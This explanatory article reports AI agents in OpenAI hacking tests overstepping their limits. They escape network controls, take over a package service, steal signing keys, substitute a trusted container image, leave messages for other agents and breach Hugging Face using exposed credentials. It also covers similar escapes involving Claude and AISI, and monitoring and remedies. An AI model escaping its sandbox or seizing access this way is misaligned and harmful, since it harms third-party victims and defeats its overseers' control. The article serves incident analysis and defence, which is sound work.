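| Keys | Many workloads shared one login to the package service, and agents later stole the key that signed its administrator tokens | Shared login removed and the affected cluster rebuilt |
| Update channel for container images | An agent stored its own image under a trusted image's name; OpenAI found no machine that had run it | More restrictions on supporting services |
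| Host kernel | On 19 July agents used a publicly known flaw to take over a machine beneath the package service | Affected machines reinstalled, with regular automated tests for flaws |

The network gate still blocked the direct connection after the agent took over its virtual machine. But the package service needed its own connection, and the agent could make that service send requests on its behalf.

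The package service kept its signing key where its own software could read it, so agents that took over the service could make administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents from a different model found key material that the earlier agents had left in a shared store and used it to gain administrator access too. If the service had used a remote signer, the earlier agents would not have had the key and could not have left it in the store.

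Substituting the image was an attack on an update channel. A machine that fetched the image by its trusted name alone could have received the agent's version. Checking the image against a signed list of hashes, as The Update Framework does, should have exposed the substitution.

### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had chances to stop the agents earlier. In May an internal team saw an agent use the package service to leave messages for other agents and gain forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scan to the hacking test and decided they did not need to stop it.

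A second alert followed on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents made the package service fail. Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, so staff took the service offline, revoked credentials, blocked the flaws they had found and deployed a rebuilt version. The tests resumed on 7 July, and early the next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

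The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, using credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. In under 13 hours they went from running code on a single worker to holding administrator access across several clusters. According to Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the company cut off their access on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

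On 19 July, an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. The investigation turned up Hugging Face credentials, but OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests only on 20 July. It then stopped the tests. The victim had ended the intrusion after about two days, while OpenAI took 12 days from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July to make the connection, and 23 days from the first security alert.

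Some smaller gates held. A few of the credentials that agents took from Hugging Face gave access to only one machine, and the system refused when an agent tried to use them more widely. An agent also proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but the change was never released. The proposal did start an automated test that made a network connection, so code can have effects before anyone approves it.

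Monitors that read the models' reasoning now send alerts to an on-call team at OpenAI. If the team cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, it is expected to pause the work. OpenAI says, based on a check made with hindsight, that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. People received the June alert and let the test continue, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than the new monitors.

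### Misconfigured gates and defeated gates

Anthropic contrasts its own incidents, in which Claude used a path that was already open, with OpenAI's, in which the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw. The distinction matters mainly because the two kinds of incident need different remedies.

A simple test can find a gate left open. Before each run, a harmless program inside the sandbox could try to reach an outside address, and the run would start only if the attempt failed. This would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but it would not have prevented OpenAI's, because the network controls there did refuse direct connections. Protecting against a defeated gate requires a second control that doesn't share its weakness, and staff who stop the work when the first control fails.

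AISI chose to leave its gate open, so a test of the settings would have found nothing wrong. AISI says it did not revisit that choice quickly enough as models became more capable. A company that gives an agent internet access therefore needs to review that decision whenever it changes the model, even if the settings stay the same.

Open gates can also be harder to notice. OpenAI's agents set off alerts by scanning networks, making a service fail and using credentials in unusual ways. Claude's connections didn't break any enforced rule, and its earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months.

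The two kinds of failure often occur together. OpenAI's agents needed previously unknown flaws to reach the internet, but they also benefited from a shared login, a store that anyone on the network could read, and a host with a publicly known kernel flaw. Once outside, both companies' models relied heavily on ordinary weaknesses in the victims' systems, such as exposed credentials. Short-lived credentials would have removed some of these openings, however the agents had got out.

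### What never gets reported

Like the attack tests, these cases don't show how often gates fail. When a registry rejects a malicious upload or a kernel refuses to open a file, there is usually no victim and no public report. The refusals at Hugging Face are known only because investigators reconstructed an attack that had succeeded elsewhere. A collection of incidents therefore makes gates look weaker than they are.

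Successful attacks that nobody notices create the opposite error. The victims in Anthropic's case had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic looked for them only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. Other companies may have similar records that they have not searched.

Even the figures with a known total do not measure how well gates work. Anthropic's incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122. The tasks, models and internet access differed, and neither figure shows how often a gate refused a harmful action. To estimate a gate's success rate, an operator would have to log each refusal, have someone judge whether the refused action was harmful, and check the permitted actions for harm.
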